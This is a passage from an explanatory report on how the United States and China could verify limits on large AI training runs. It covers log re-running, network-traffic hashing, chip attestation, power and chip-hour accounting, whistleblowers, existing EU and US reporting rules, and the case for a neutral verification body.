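| Re-running samples | That the logged work produced the declared model | Needs research | Little more than pass or fail at a secure test site; otherwise code, data and model |
| Recording network traffic | That declared inputs and outputs match what crossed the cables | Detailed designs | The amount and timing of traffic |
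| Attestation by chips | Which software and data a chip used | In commercial use, but not secure enough against major powers | Little about the work, but perhaps the chip's design |
| Power measurement | That the total amount of work is plausible | Basic meters available now | The site's capacity and working pattern |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the four claims | Available now | Anything staff know, unless the parties limit the questions |

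### Re-running part of the log

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If they also record which data they used between one copy and the next, someone else can repeat that stretch of training and check whether they get the same result. Researchers call this kind of record "proof of learning".

The inspecting side can stop a developer from rewriting the log later by collecting a hash of each saved copy during training. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Under START I, analysts could similarly check that two strings of bits in encapsulated data matched without knowing what the bits measured.

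Suppose a log divides the 90-day run into 1,000 equal stretches, and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors choose 30 at random, their chance of picking at least one falsified stretch is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. But they would have to repeat 3 per cent of the run, which would take 1,000 similar chips 54 days. Dividing the run into shorter stretches would reduce the work.

The wait could matter more for AI training runs than it did for missiles. Telemetry tapes could arrive 65 days after a flight without much harm because a state needs years to build and deploy a new missile, but a developer can start using a model the day its training ends.

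Repeating a calculation may also give a slightly different answer, so inspectors would have to accept approximate matches. Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer might exploit this kind of test to claim work it never did, and Baker and colleagues call for further tests to catch such forgeries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no system that could handle the largest training runs at a reasonable cost.

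Keeping a tamper-evident record is easier. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that signs and hashes a record of each training job's model, data and settings. It handles fairly simple models that classify images or make predictions from tables. Its signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since the job finished, but not that the owner recorded every job.

Re-running also requires an agreed site, because no developer would let a rival state take its model away. Baker and colleagues suggest a small test centre guarded by both sides. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room around them and check everything that left, which might be only a yes-or-no answer.

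Only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include re-running, while seven include inspectors at data centres.

### Recording network traffic

The closest substitute for a listening station is a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how one could work:

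1. Everything that enters or leaves the data centre passes through a gateway, which calculates hashes of the contents.
2. The inspecting side receives only the hashes and notes when they arrived.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure test centre.
5. Computers there check whether the data fit the declared work.

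The owner cannot substitute different records afterwards, because the other side already has the hashes. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of challenges needed for that chance is the same however much traffic the data centre handles.

The design also lets the owner check for spying. The hashes travel through an optical fibre, and a simple splitter gives the owner a copy of the signal, so the owner can confirm that only the expected hashes went to the other side. Neither government has to trust a processor that the other made.

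The gateway is meant to stop the owner from secretly getting the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it would not stop the computation itself. It works only if inspectors can be sure that the results have no other way out. The owner also has to store a huge amount of data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

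Recorders between the chips inside a data centre would show much more about the computation, but they are much harder to build. According to Baker and colleagues, the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices outside the chips in general. They think engineers might develop and install some in several months, though they admit that nobody knows how hard or expensive the network version would be at full scale.

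Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic between chips instead of recording it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to other chips. The slow connection could carry written answers but would be too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. However, developers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so a limit that works today may not work for long.

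### Statements signed by the chips

Some AI chips can already produce an attestation, a signed record of the software they are running. This relies on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and confidential computing, which lets a program process data that the machine's owner cannot read.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. All three could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and none had to show its data to the others. Harack believes this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but does not think current versions would withstand a serious attack by the United States or China, because their designers did not have such opponents in mind.

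Baker and colleagues have similar doubts. They cite a report by Intel that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Some proposals would add a meter to each chip to count its operations. That would solve the problem of unknown utilisation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that developing the meter would take 18 months to four years and getting it into enough chips would take another four years.

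An attestation also covers only the work that the chip reports. To show that a data centre did nothing else, inspectors would need to know that the owner could not switch off the reporting or discard records.

### Power and chip-hours

The hypothetical run on 20,000 chips should draw roughly 20 megawatts for 90 days. If a meter showed 30 megawatts, the owner would need to explain the difference. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations from a data centre's energy use, though they think this may reveal only large violations.

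Power readings are weaker evidence of what the chips were doing, since a climate simulation can use as much electricity as a training run. Programs that combine power with other readings have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but in data centres whose users were not trying to hide anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic tests against evasion, and no published false-alarm rate for methods based on power alone.

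Power readings may be more useful for what researchers call compute accounting. As Scher and Thiergart explain, the owner accounts for the time its chips were available, and inspectors work out whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a violation. Suppose the declared run took place at a site with 25,000 chips:

| Use over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 43.2 |
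| Customers' work | 7.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.8 |
| **Total available** | **54.0** |

At the same speed and utilisation, the unexplained hours would be enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3 per cent of the treaty's limit, so nobody could have hidden a banned run in them. But 40 sites with similar gaps would together have enough unexplained time for a banned run, if a state could combine their work efficiently.

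The calculation also assumes that the work attributed to customers really was theirs, so inspectors would still need to re-run some of it or check it in another way. They might also need to install millions of sensors if every chip had its own. One sensor for each server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues think sensors suit agreements that can tolerate fairly large errors. The tolerable error will shrink if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations.

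### Asking the people involved

A large training project needs many people, any of whom might notice that a declaration was false. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 (not counting staff at its partner Microsoft), Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini.

If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent with 300 people (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and 18 per cent with 20. The real chances could be much lower, because a state that planned to cheat would try to keep the group small and loyal, and its members would influence one another. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs.

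Staff can expose a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore propose showing staff some of the claims in confidence and giving them regular meetings with inspectors, so that an employer could not easily cut off contact. Financial rewards might also help. Wasil and colleagues cite an American financial case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after their information led to a $415 million settlement.

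Interviews may catch even employees who do not intend to reveal anything, because those who have agreed on a false story have to keep it consistent under questioning. The parties could protect trade secrets by limiting interviews to a narrow list of agreed topics, but employees could then prepare their answers more easily.

Staff could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks, because those attempts require people to alter chips, install hidden equipment or write false logs.

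### Military data centres

Governments would be most reluctant to allow inspections of the computers that their armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some of these computers in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the chips at a joint facility before the owner moved the container to a secret location. Devices inside the container would then report over a network whether anyone had opened it and whether the chips were being used within the rules.

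The idea resembles the effort to count mobile missiles without helping an enemy target them, and it has similar problems. The reports might reveal the container's location, and every repair might require a trip back to the joint facility. Harack and colleagues call the proposal highly speculative.

### How far the work has got

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. They thought more physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, could often make up for missing technology. Eight months later, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

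Funding for this work has been small so far. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure devices that would monitor AI chips, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work from a funding round announced in 2025. Even at the high end, the total would be less than half of what the American government spent on tags for missiles.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Both the traffic recorders and the sensors depend on a secure test centre to analyse the results, and Baker and colleagues list building one as an unsolved problem. A state that corrupted this centre could defeat both layers at once. The three layers that rely on people would still work, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined government.

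### What companies already have to report

Some governments already require companies to report large training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a possible "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

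Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the notice may be due before training ends. The hypothetical run would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 14.5 days, so the Commission should receive the notice by day 29, two months before the run finished.

Developers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the model's design, and they must keep records of their method. The count includes the main run, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. PPC Land, a news site, reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent. That seems reasonable for deciding which companies need closer supervision. It would be very loose for a treaty, since 30 per cent of the hypothetical run is 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost twice the EU's threshold.

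President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs and the biggest computing clusters, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Some states have since passed their own laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. These laws deal more with safety plans and accidents than with individual training runs.

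*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the European and American reporting rules relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. The rules also have companies report to a government but do not require the United States and China to tell each other anything, and a government could keep its own projects out of such reports. Still, a state would need such records from its companies before it could make an accurate declaration to a rival.

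### Rival governments or a neutral body

Scher and Thiergart had in mind a direct arrangement in which the United States and China would verify each other's compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter Amodo, argues that the right tools would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

National checks have some practical advantages. Baker and colleagues expect that a neutral body would take longer to set up and, as with START I, would lack the major powers' intelligence. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

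That last argument depends on each rival exposing the other's violations. Each would usually have good reason to do so, but two governments that both wanted to exceed a limit might prefer to say nothing. Other countries would then have no way of knowing about the violations, especially if the two governments discussed compliance in private, as the parties to START I did.

The best reason for a neutral body is the risk of theft. An inspector could steal an AI model by copying it, which American officers could not do with the Russian missiles they inspected. Baker and colleagues think states may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, studies the IAEA's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI.

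*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also favours an international body modelled on the IAEA, but only after domestic rules and bilateral agreements, arguing that nuclear controls developed in a similar order. The history does not really support this, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons.

Harack and colleagues propose a compromise that requires neutral equipment but not neutral inspectors. The two governments would build and guard a data centre together, and each could use it to test the other's declarations without seeing the underlying data. The tests could also stay secret. Harack explains that a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass. The governments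 would have to choose the location carefully, because a state that left the agreement might seize any equipment on its territory.

Baker and colleagues mention two other compromises. A national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. AI systems could also act as auditors, since operators can erase an AI system's memory of an inspection but not a human inspector's. Both governments would have to trust the AI auditor.

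National checks and a jointly guarded test centre could probably be enough for an agreement between only the United States and China, for much the same reasons that two-sided checks suited the United States and Russia. A wider agreement would need a neutral body much more.

The two governments would also have to decide how to respond to unclear results, such as a re-run that almost matches or 1.8 million unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues list several options, from asking for an explanation to demanding that a cluster stop work temporarily.
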